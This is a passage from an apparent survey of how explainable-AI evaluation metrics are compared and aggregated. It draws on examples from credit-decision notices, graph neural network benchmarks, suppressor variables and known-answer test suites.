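A group can count towards two criteria. The list is shorter than Co-12 partly because Dembinsky and colleagues left out composition, confidence, context and controllability, which concern how an explanation is presented or a particular user.

They also merged correctness and completeness into faithfulness, arguing that the two are hard to evaluate separately in practice. This is questionable. In the loan model with three features, comprehensiveness favoured the payment record and sufficiency favoured the salary. Dembinsky and colleagues treat metrics like comprehensiveness as tests of correctness and metrics like sufficiency as tests of completeness. A profile with a single entry for faithfulness would have to average the two results or include only one,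 which would hide the conflict from the reader.

### How many metrics work for more than one type of explanation

If VXAI unified measurement, one could apply the same metric to an attribution and a counterfactual and compare the results. The catalogue gives some reason to think this is possible, since 22 of the 41 groups carry labels for more than one type of explanation, and 15 carry labels for all five. But the labels include metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues think someone could adapt to a type, as well as those that researchers have already used on it.

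| Type of explanation | Groups with reported use | Adaptable, no reported use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Surrogates | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Free text | 2 | 15 | 17 |

Researchers have reported using only 11 of the catalogue's groups of measures on more than one type of explanation. Six of the 11 cover both attributions and examples: size, agreement across models, coverage, repeatability, run time and robustness. Those six do not measure faithfulness. Four of the other five do, but three of them cover only attributions and concepts, and the fourth compares explanations with reference explanations. The catalogue therefore contains no reference-free measure of faithfulness that researchers have used on both attributions and counterfactuals, or on both attributions and prose.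 GEF, which is too recent to appear in the catalogue, is an attempt to fill that gap.

The catalogue covers free-text explanations least well. One of its two groups of metrics for them needs a reference explanation, so robustness is the only property in the catalogue that researchers have measured for free text without one.

Calling a metric "adaptable" can also obscure how much work remains. One group of metrics scores an explanation by how closely it agrees with the output of a trusted method, often Shapley values. All 19 papers behind this group deal with attributions, but DFKI lists it as applicable to any type of explanation, provided that a suitable reference method and similarity measure exist. Finding these is still an unsolved problem for counterfactuals and prose. Even for attributions, DFKI notes the objection that two methods may agree because they share a bias.

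Dembinsky and colleagues point out that every explanation type has at least one metric for every criterion, but the faithfulness metrics measure different things. For counterfactuals, the metric may be the share that change the model's prediction; for surrogates, the rate of agreement with the original model; and for attributions, the drop in the model's score when the top features are removed. A counterfactual method and a surrogate that each score 0.9 on their own tests are therefore not necessarily equally faithful. On this evidence, VXAI provides common measurements for run time and repeatability, but mainly a common vocabulary for faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments and that the use of metrics on the additional types is unvalidated.

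A common vocabulary is still worth having. In some papers, for instance, "stability" means that similar inputs get similar explanations, and in others it means that repeated runs on one input give similar explanations. A randomized method can give different explanations from run to run even where the model behaves smoothly, while a deterministic method gives the same explanation every run but can still give very different ones for similar inputs.

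### Turning a profile into a ranking

A lender who needs one explanation method cannot use a profile of scores to choose it until someone decides how to weigh the criteria against each other. Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for combining scores but no consensus on how to do it.

The simplest is to rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and take the mean. A common way of rescaling gives the best method in the comparison 1 and the worst 0, which makes the result depend on who else is competing. Suppose higher is better on both of these metrics:

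| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.55 | 0.00 |

In a comparison of P, Q and R, the rescaled means are 0.5 for P and 0.9 for Q. If S replaces R, they are 0.83 for P and 0.5 for Q. The order of P and Q reverses even though their raw scores are the same, and the third method comes last in both comparisons. Rescaling between fixed endpoints prevents this. Some researchers use the metric's theoretical limits as endpoints, or the scores of a random and a perfect explanation.

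A mean also lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. The method that always names the same concept could score 1 for robustness, repeatability and brevity and 0 for faithfulness. Its mean would be 0.75, higher than that of a method with 0.7 on all four. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, avoids this because it falls to zero when any score does. Dembinsky and colleagues also rank the criteria themselves, putting faithfulness first, then repeatability and robustness, then brevity and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They doubt that any exact order could suit every case.

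Metrics with different units, such as seconds and probabilities, can be combined by ranking the methods on each metric and averaging each method's ranks. However, this ignores the size of the differences between methods, so a lead of 0.01 between neighbours in a ranking counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

Mean ranks are also sensitive to duplicates. Suppose metric 1 ranks three methods A, B, C and metric 2 ranks them B, C, A. Now add near-copies of metric 1 that produce the same order:

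| Metrics in the average | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 and metric 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
| With one copy of metric 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | A and B tie |
| With two copies of metric 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 | A |

The copies raise the weight of metric 1 from a half to three quarters without adding any information about the methods, and A wins whenever that weight exceeds two thirds. Averages of rescaled scores have the same weakness.

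Shared criteria matter in practice because researchers have invented far more metrics for some criteria than for others. Of the 25 groups of metrics in VXAI with reported use on attributions, nine measure faithfulness and one measures run time. An evaluator who took one metric from each group and averaged the ranks would give faithfulness nine times the weight of run time. That ratio might be reasonable, but it would come from what researchers have published rather than from anyone's judgement about what matters.

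### Pareto fronts

A Pareto front requires no weights. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and the front consists of the methods that no other method dominates. In the example above, B dominates C, while A and B are both on the front. Adding exact copies of metric 1 does not change this. However, the front does not rank A and B against each other.

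Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used Pareto fronts to compare explanations of graph neural networks. These models work on data made of nodes and connections (edges), such as bank accounts and the payments between them. An explanation here assigns importance both to the features of the nodes and to the edges. Nerini and colleagues ran eight attribution methods on ten tasks, which produced about two million explanations, and measured four things:

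- Pertinence compares removal in the explanation's order with removal in random order. It is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the model's output further. Chance is about 0.5, but ties count against the explanation, so a lower score does not prove that it is worse than random.
- Effective compactness is the number of changes, up to 100, that it takes to alter the prediction when one starts with the most important elements. Lower is better.
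- Stability is the similarity between repeated runs on the same input, which VXAI calls consistency.
- Time is the number of seconds per explanation.

The averages for five of the methods on edge classification, where the model predicts something about a pair of nodes, were:

| Method | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Compactness, features | Compactness, edges | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
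| Input×Gradient | 0.87 | 0.83 | 28.7 | 50.9 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 27.7 | 48.7 | 0.73 |
| Deconvolution | 0.56 | 0.81 | 86.9 | 50.7 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 44.7 | 63.3 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 90.8 | 82.9 | 12.43 |

Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, beats GNNExplainer and GraphMask on every reported measure, even though those two were designed specifically for graphs. It is also more stable because, unlike them, it always gives the same answer. No choice of weights could therefore rank it below either method. Integrated Gradients is slightly better than Input×Gradient on some measures but takes over 30 times as long, so neither is better on every criterion. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient because they consider the gain too small for the extra time, which is a modest and visible judgement about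 weights.

Deconvolution, another gradient-based method, is on the Pareto front for this task when all the benchmark's measures are included, even though its feature pertinence is close to chance. Input×Gradient fails to dominate it only because Deconvolution needs 50.7 edge removals and Input×Gradient needs 50.9, and both figures have a standard deviation of about 15. Such accidents become more likely as one adds metrics. Adding a near-copy of an existing metric, different only by noise, can be enough to put a poor method on the front.

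Nerini and colleagues plotted their fronts for two metrics at a time, which can mislead in the opposite direction. For example, three methods might each be best on two of three criteria and worst on the remaining one, while a fourth is in the middle on all three. One of the three dominates the fourth in every two-criterion plot, but none dominates it on all three criteria together, and a user who wants no serious weakness might prefer it.

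Two of the benchmark's metrics also probably overlap. Nerini and colleagues present effective compactness as a measure of how much a person has to take in, and pertinence as a measure of faithfulness. Both come from the same sequence of removals, and the plots showed no significant trade-off between them. Dembinsky and colleagues classify the number of features needed to change a prediction as a measure of faithfulness. If they are right, Input×Gradient's success on both metrics is closer to one finding than two.

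The results also cover a narrow range of explanations. Nerini and colleagues included only open-source methods that score features and edges on every kind of task, which excluded several well-known methods made for graphs, such as SubgraphX and PGExplainer. They left counterfactuals to future work. Input×Gradient is undominated among eight attribution methods, but this is little evidence of how it compares with other forms of explanation.

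### What defenders of a profile can reply

Defenders can answer that these are problems with rankings, and that a profile of scores need not be turned into a ranking. A reader who sees all the scores can tell that Deconvolution does well on edges and badly on features, which an average would hide. When someone has to make a decision, minimum standards may be enough. Nerini and colleagues suggest a pertinence of at least 0.6 for both features and edges, which only Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients reach in the table above. However, the researchers derived this threshold from the same benchmark, and they advise users to check pertinence again on their own data. Most metrics in VXAI have no accepted threshold.

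Grouping correlated metrics and averaging within each group first partly corrects for duplication. In the example with A, B and C, the three versions of metric 1 then count as one, and B wins again with 1.5. But someone has to decide which metrics belong together. Effective compactness would count separately under Nerini and colleagues' classification but would be averaged with pertinence under Dembinsky and colleagues'. Measured correlations would be a better guide than either classification if they hold across models and datasets.

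Someone still has to choose the weights, so it is best to state how the ranking depends on them. A result such as "B is best unless metric 1 gets more than two thirds of the weight" is more useful than a bare ranking because readers can apply their own priorities. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that a user may weight the criteria differently for each application or ignore some of them. A shared list of criteria can therefore support many rankings, and the reasons for preferring one have to come from the application.

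## The case for choosing the metric by the explanation's use

Defenders of a profile weigh faithfulness against brevity or speed according to the application. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the application must first determine which measure of faithfulness to use. In their view, faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because it calls for accuracy without specifying what the explanation claims. Until someone specifies the claim, there is no correct faithfulness ranking for a metric to recover. They make this argument only for attributions and rationales, though they think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals.

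### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

The choice between two metrics hardly matters if they put explanations in the same order, even if their units and scales differ. Shanklin and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of disagreement. Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score and some input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders of faithfulness.

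Their four-feature example shows that no two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness always rank attributions the same way. All four features are on in the input, where the score is 20, and switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the top two features of each attribution.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
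|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution lists the four single-feature drops exactly, so it has perfect infidelity when each change switches off one feature. But it has the worst sufficiency, because the score is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are kept. For the same reason, the third attribution has the best comprehensiveness, since removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2. One constructed case satisfies the definition of rank-non-equivalence, so two metrics may meet it and still agree on almost every explanation that a lender or developer sees.

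### Three choices inside a metric

To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write each metric as a combination of three components:

- The distribution of comparisons, ν, determines which altered inputs x′ the evaluator compares with the original input x. A single comparison is written ω.
- The assessment rule, ℓ, turns the model's scores at x and x′ into a verdict on the explanation, usually a number that is higher when the result is more favourable.
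- The aggregation rule, A, combines the verdicts, usually by taking their mean.

faithfulness of e = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

They call this formula the faithfulness functional, and a particular choice of the three components a faithfulness specification. For infidelity, ν draws a change I from whatever distribution the evaluator has chosen, and x′ is x − I. The assessment rule is the squared error of the attribution's forecast, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

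ℓ(ω) = − ( s(x) − s(x′) − φ·(x − x′) )²

A is the mean, and the result is the original infidelity with its sign reversed.

Three conditions limit which metrics the notation can cover. The distribution may not use the model further when selecting comparisons, and the assessment may use the model only through s(x) and s(x′). For any two explanations of the same output, the translated metric must also give the same ranking as the original. These conditions exclude tests that alter the model, such as ROAR, which removes features from the data and retrains the model. Shanklin and colleagues translate eight metrics and sort them under three headings.

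| Heading | Metric | Altered inputs | Result that favours the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The forecast matches the change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets replaced | Subsets with more attribution cause larger drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top k features replaced, for several k | The score falls |
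| Dependence | PGI | Noise on the top k features | The score moves, in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Area under the insertion curve | Top k features restored, for several k | The score is high |
| Retained support and invariance | PGU | Noise on all other features | The score hardly moves |

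Seven of the eight metrics use a mean, and the eighth, faithfulness correlation, uses a correlation. Some of the metrics are closely related. For example, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve have the same assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons.

Unlike the common notation of Guo and colleagues, the functional supports multiple metrics. It leaves three choices open and favours no particular option for any of them, so it serves mainly to list the decisions an evaluator has to defend.

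### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues take from measurement theory three possible sources of disagreement:

- People may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they have rival concepts of fairness. One person might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and another might require only that removing the explanation lowers the score.
- People may share a concept that is incompletely specified, and make it precise in different ways for different settings.
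- People may agree on the exact quantity and use different indicators to estimate it. Their disagreement would then be measurement error, and one could resolve it by checking whether the indicators converge.

They choose incomplete specification. All eight metrics evaluate an explanation using the model's scores at x and at the altered inputs, which suggests a shared concept. They hold that the metrics define different quantities, rather than giving noisy estimates of the same one, because each translation reproduces its metric exactly.

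Neither reason is conclusive. The shared standard comes partly from the conditions on the functional, which allow only metrics that use the model's scores. These conditions exclude in advance the criterion of anyone who thinks faithfulness concerns the internal computation. Metrics with exact definitions can still share a target. A household survey and a tax register each have their own precise definition of income, but economists treat both as imperfect measures of the same thing.

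Their better, independent argument is that one can only check accuracy against a definite claim, and an attribution or a rationale does not come with one. A rationale could mean that the output depended on the marked features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those features were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. An attribution is just as ambiguous, since one can read its numbers as forecasts of score changes, as a ranking, or as a way to select the top few features. The right reading may depend on how people use the explanation, since one can't determine it from the numbers alone.

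### Reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. The official interpretation of the rule doesn't prescribe a single method for selecting the principal reasons or require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the legislative history, the notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to help applicants improve their record or correct mistakes in it.

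The procedure under examination comes from Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as "length of credit history".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.
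4. Name the k factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation does. A lender that adopts the procedure therefore also adopts a metric, which the purpose of the notice may or may not justify.

One choice is the reference profile. Nair and colleagues allow several and illustrate with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice explains a refusal and should show where the application fell short of qualifying.

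The difference can matter even in a linear model. Suppose each percentage point of credit utilization (the share of available credit in use) adds 0.04 to the log-odds of default, and each missed payment adds 0.9. An applicant has 80% utilization and two missed payments. Compared with an excellent borrower at 10% and no missed payments, the applicant's utilization adds 2.8 to the log-odds and the missed payments add 1.8. Compared with a borderline approval at 50% and no missed payments, utilization adds 1.2 and missed payments still add 1.8, so missed payments become the main reason.

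The other choice concerns interactions between factors. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency independently raises the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so credit history and utilization get 2 each. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

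Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the cutoff, this correction would turn the refusal into an approval, while correcting only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not. If the credit bureau had misreported the utilization, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

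One might respond by ranking factors by their individual effects, meaning the fall in the log-odds when one corrects that factor alone. That rule has problems of its own, as the three most relevant notices show:

| Two reasons named | Sum of Shapley shares | Sum of individual effects | Effect of correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and utilization | 4 | 8 | 4 |
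| Utilization and delinquency | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Each column has a different winner. Individual effects favour naming credit history and utilization, although correcting utilization after credit history achieves nothing. The last column, the comprehensiveness of the notice, favours a mixed pair of delinquency and either utilization or credit history, and the two choices score equally well.

Shanklin and colleagues also describe the opposite interaction, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place, so individual effects give neither factor any credit, as happened with the salary and the guarantor in the three-feature loan model. They conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against the Shapley ranking but does not provide a rule to replace it.

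### Mathematical limits on a general ranking

A result about explanation methods also supports choosing the metric by the explanation's use. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight attribution methods all fit a simple linear model to the original model around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs the fit should cover, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure error. Plain gradients cover inputs with vanishingly small random noise, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, covers larger noise. LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) both cover inputs with random groups of features removed, but weight those groups differently. Some popular methods, including Grad-CAM, do not fit this scheme.

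Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to any explanation of this kind. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any simple model of the chosen type could achieve. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. The theorem assumes an error measure that is zero only when the two models agree throughout the neighbourhood. If the original model is itself linear, a single explanation can be right everywhere, so d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

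The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, and such a neighbourhood may not interest anyone. An experiment by Han and colleagues is more relevant to practice. They trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 statistics, explained 100 of its predictions, and altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. If a method is good, these alterations should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best when they set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added Gaussian noise.

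Han and colleagues still think one can choose partly on general grounds. They require a method to return the model's weights when the model is linear, which for continuous data favours gradients and SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients in its usual form. But this requirement assumes that an explanation should report rates of change. If a linear model gives a feature the weight 0.5 and the feature's value is 4, the gradient is 0.5, the rate at which the score changes with the feature. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives 2, the feature's contribution to the score. Both are right, so the choice between them again depends on what the reader wants to know.

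Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how badly a method suited to one question can fail on another. They consider methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline distribution.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline.

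The difficulty arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose an approval score is 0.2 at an income of zero, rises to 0.8 at $40,000 and then falls, passing 0.6 at $50,000. A second model also starts at 0.2 but keeps rising, passing 0.4 at $40,000 and 0.6 at $50,000. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 0.4 under both models for an applicant earning $50,000. The attribution therefore cannot show whether earning a little more would lower the applicant's score, as in the first model, or raise it, as in the second.

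The theorem generalises this to any rule that uses only the attribution to distinguish two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. The probabilities of a correct answer that the rule can guarantee under each behaviour sum to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues make two main assumptions. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are usually rich enough, but linear models are not.

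The theorem does not show how ordinary trained networks behave, because its guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), gradient explanations are informative if the model's gradients are smooth and bounded, but not if the model could be a polynomial of any degree.

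Completeness matters to a lender who wants to divide a score gap among several factors, because the attributions must add up to the gap. An applicant who asks what to change needs a different kind of explanation, and she would choose the wrong method if she relied on a metric that rewarded completeness.

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) fit seven faithfulness metrics for graph neural networks into one template with two settings: how to measure the change in the model's output, and which alterations of the graph to allow. They prove that changing the allowed alterations can move an explanation's score across the whole range of the measure. For sufficiency, the proof starts from an explanation with a perfect score and assumes that some graph contains the explanation but receives a completely different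 prediction. An evaluator who tests only that graph will give the explanation the worst possible score.

Azzolin and colleagues argue that such graphs are common, but it would be odd for an evaluator to test only one of them. The reversals they observed in practice were much milder. On one synthetic dataset, explanations from the model LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and those from the model GSAT scored 78. Under a different set of allowed alterations, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. The standard deviations over five training runs were between 1 and 3 points, so the two models were nearly tied under both settings.

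### Whether the use settles the metric

A developer could describe the use in whatever way makes a flattering metric look appropriate. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could manipulate a metric's settings to overstate faithfulness and then withhold them. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify the full specification, which would address the withholding but do less to prevent a self-serving choice. A lender that would rather not mention utilization could openly adopt the Shapley procedure and truthfully say that it avoids counting a joint effect twice. It would be safer to fix the specification before anyone sees the scores, or to have someone other than the lender choose it. A universal metric would not remove the problem, because infidelity and faithfulness correlation also have settings that can change which method scores best.

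One use can also have several purposes, which is a harder problem. Suppose utilization interacts with the applicant's postcode instead of her credit history, and postcode in this city stands in for race. The Shapley shares are still 2 and 2, and the notice still lists delinquency and inquiries. The postcode is the most important factor to disclose if the purpose is to discourage discrimination, but utilization matters more for helping the applicant qualify, since she can pay down a card more easily than move house. The law gives the notice both purposes, and a notice with only two reasons may have to favour one purpose over the other.

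Even the better-supported choice, the reference profile, remains partly open. The official interpretation gives the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the average among all applicants as examples of acceptable benchmarks. Shanklin and colleagues have good arguments for a benchmark near the passing score, but leave the assessment and aggregation rules to future work, and the rule permits either benchmark. The explanation's use has therefore narrowed one choice and left the others unsettled, even with a statute, official commentary and a legislative history to draw on, and a developer debugging an image classifier has much less guidance than that.

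A precise use sometimes makes the metric less necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that someone who asks whether the output changes when a feature changes can query the model directly. They calculate that for ten features, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of real sensitivities without false alarms. That person could use the answers to check an explanation, or do without one. This works only for questions about nearby inputs, and in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

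Choosing a metric by the explanation's use does not make every metric defensible. Azzolin and colleagues found that padding an explanation with irrelevant edges does not change its score on three common metrics of necessity, the counterpart of comprehensiveness for graphs. Two of these metrics remove the whole explanation, and the third removes each of its edges with a fixed probability. In a test on GSAT's explanations, where higher scores are better, the top 30% of edges scored 18 on the third metric and the top 90% scored 21. On a replacement metric that removes a fixed number of edges, they scored 54 and 34. Anyone who wants an explanation to separate relevant edges from irrelevant ones has reason to prefer the replacement, whether they are auditing a bank or debugging a model.

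## The case for testing against known answers first

A metric can suit the way an explanation is used and still give high scores to wrong explanations. Checking for this requires cases where the right explanation is known. A fourth group of researchers would therefore put off ranking methods until someone has defined exactly what problem an explanation must solve and tested the methods on cases with known answers. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue for this order of work in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), which was published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

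Haufe and colleagues object that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then look for datasets on which it seems useful. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. They would instead start by asking users what they need to know and stating it as a formal problem. They would then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers, before turning to robustness and other secondary qualities.

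Shanklin and colleagues also start from what an explanation is used for, but the metrics they consider all compare the model's scores on different inputs. Haufe and colleagues think such comparisons leave out something many users need, because a feature's role in a model depends on how the features are related in the data.

### Suppressor variables

Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions although it has no relation to the target by itself. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can use age to correct the reading. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, give a very simple version, with a signal y and unrelated noise d:

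x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

s(x) = x₁ − x₂ = y

The best model subtracts the noise and recovers the signal exactly. Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, so the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Removing x₂ by setting it to zero raises the output to 4. The attribution (4, −3) predicts this change, while (1, 0) gives all the credit to the feature that contains the signal.

| | Fall in output without x₁ | Fall in output without x₂ | Infidelity |
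|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4 | −3 | |
| Predicted by (4, −3) | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Predicted by (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Infidelity therefore gives a better score to the attribution that assigns importance to pure noise. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) tends to do the same, because adding noise to x₂ changes the output and so worsens the score of any explanation that leaves x₂ out.

More careful ways of removing features do not solve the problem. One such way is to choose replacement values that fit the remaining features. If y and d are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, this gives Shapley values of (1.5, −0.5), so x₂ still has some importance.

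A metric that removes a feature and retrains the model can also count the feature as important when it is unrelated to the class. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while x₂ is unrelated to the class but correlated with the noise in x₁. With the noise variances from their illustration (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the best classifier is right about 97% of the time with both features and 87% when retrained on x₁ alone.

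Haufe and colleagues cite proofs that gradients, LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals can all assign importance to suppressors. The removal metrics share this tendency, so they cannot reveal it. Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property as a minimum requirement. Under it, a feature may receive significant importance only if it is statistically related to the target. The Pattern method satisfies this property here. It divides each feature's covariance with the model's output by the output's variance, which gives (1, 0), the attribution with the worse infidelity.

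### Explaining the model or the data

Any explanation of this model should arguably name x₂, because the model gives it as much weight as x₁, and a developer who dropped it as unimportant would ruin the predictions. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model. They use ground truth about the model, and want an explanation to report what influences the model's output even if the model has learned a spurious relationship.

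Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer may want this. They worry about what people infer from the result. A hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex either as evidence of job performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. Sex could get a high importance score in both cases, and a regulator would want to know which reason applied.

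They also question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all. If the noise changed, x₁ and x₂ would change together and the output would stay the same. A removal metric changes x₂ but leaves the old noise in x₁. The altered input (4, 0) matches a different case, in which the signal is 4 and there is no noise.

The two sides are therefore answering different questions, one about the model and the other about the data. A loan notice must describe the factors the lender scored, so it should be able to name a suppressor, but an explanation meant to help a scientist find signs of a disease should not point to one. The example shows that a good score on removal metrics is no evidence about the data, but it does not show that these metrics misrank explanations of the model.

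The statistical association property can also be too strict for questions about the data. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is independently present in half the population. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so a method with this property could not give importance to either, although together they determine the disease completely. Haufe and colleagues list finding such interactions as one of the purposes of explanation methods.

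*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends that researchers run simulations with realistic data from their own field.

### How researchers build tests with known answers

A known-answer test requires a model whose behaviour is understood. One approach is to train an ordinary network on artificial data from which features can be removed cleanly. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because they rendered the birds from 3D models, they could produce the same picture without, for example, the beak. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so a bird with no beak was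 not out of distribution for the network.

The known answer is how much the network's score for the species drops when one part is missing. An explanation does well if it ranks the five parts by the size of these drops. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. RISE, which estimates importance by hiding random regions of the image, had the highest average rank correlation with the measured effects, at about 0.58. Most methods were much more reliable at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

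Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design to three other kinds of data:

- For binary images, they turned the birds into silhouettes and dropped three species that had become indistinguishable from others.
- For time series, they followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from the centre, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 steps. Removing a wing changes the corresponding stretch of the sequence.
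- For tables, they used three features with values in steps of 0.01. The known answer is the change in the network's output when one feature goes down by a single step.

The study compared nine explanation methods with the known answers. One measure, overlap, is the amount of importance that the explanation and the known answer share, and a perfect score is 1. For images, the study also reports an AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the explanation separates important places from randomly chosen ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

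| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, overlap | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LORE | | | | 0.78 |
| T-SHAP, windows | | | 0.42 | |
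| T-SHAP, regions | | | 0.39 | |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network, LORE derives importance from decision rules, and T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. No method did well on everything. On silhouettes, LIME had the worst overlap but the best AUC, so the ranking can depend on the choice of metric even when the right answer is known. The differences in overlap on silhouettes are also small compared with the standard deviations, which exceed 0.4 for the three leading methods.

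The other approach is to set the network's weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. Most of its tests on tabular data pair artificial data with a hand-built network that does one thing, such as cancelling one feature's effect when another is present. The correct attribution usually comes from setting features to zero in the network's formula.

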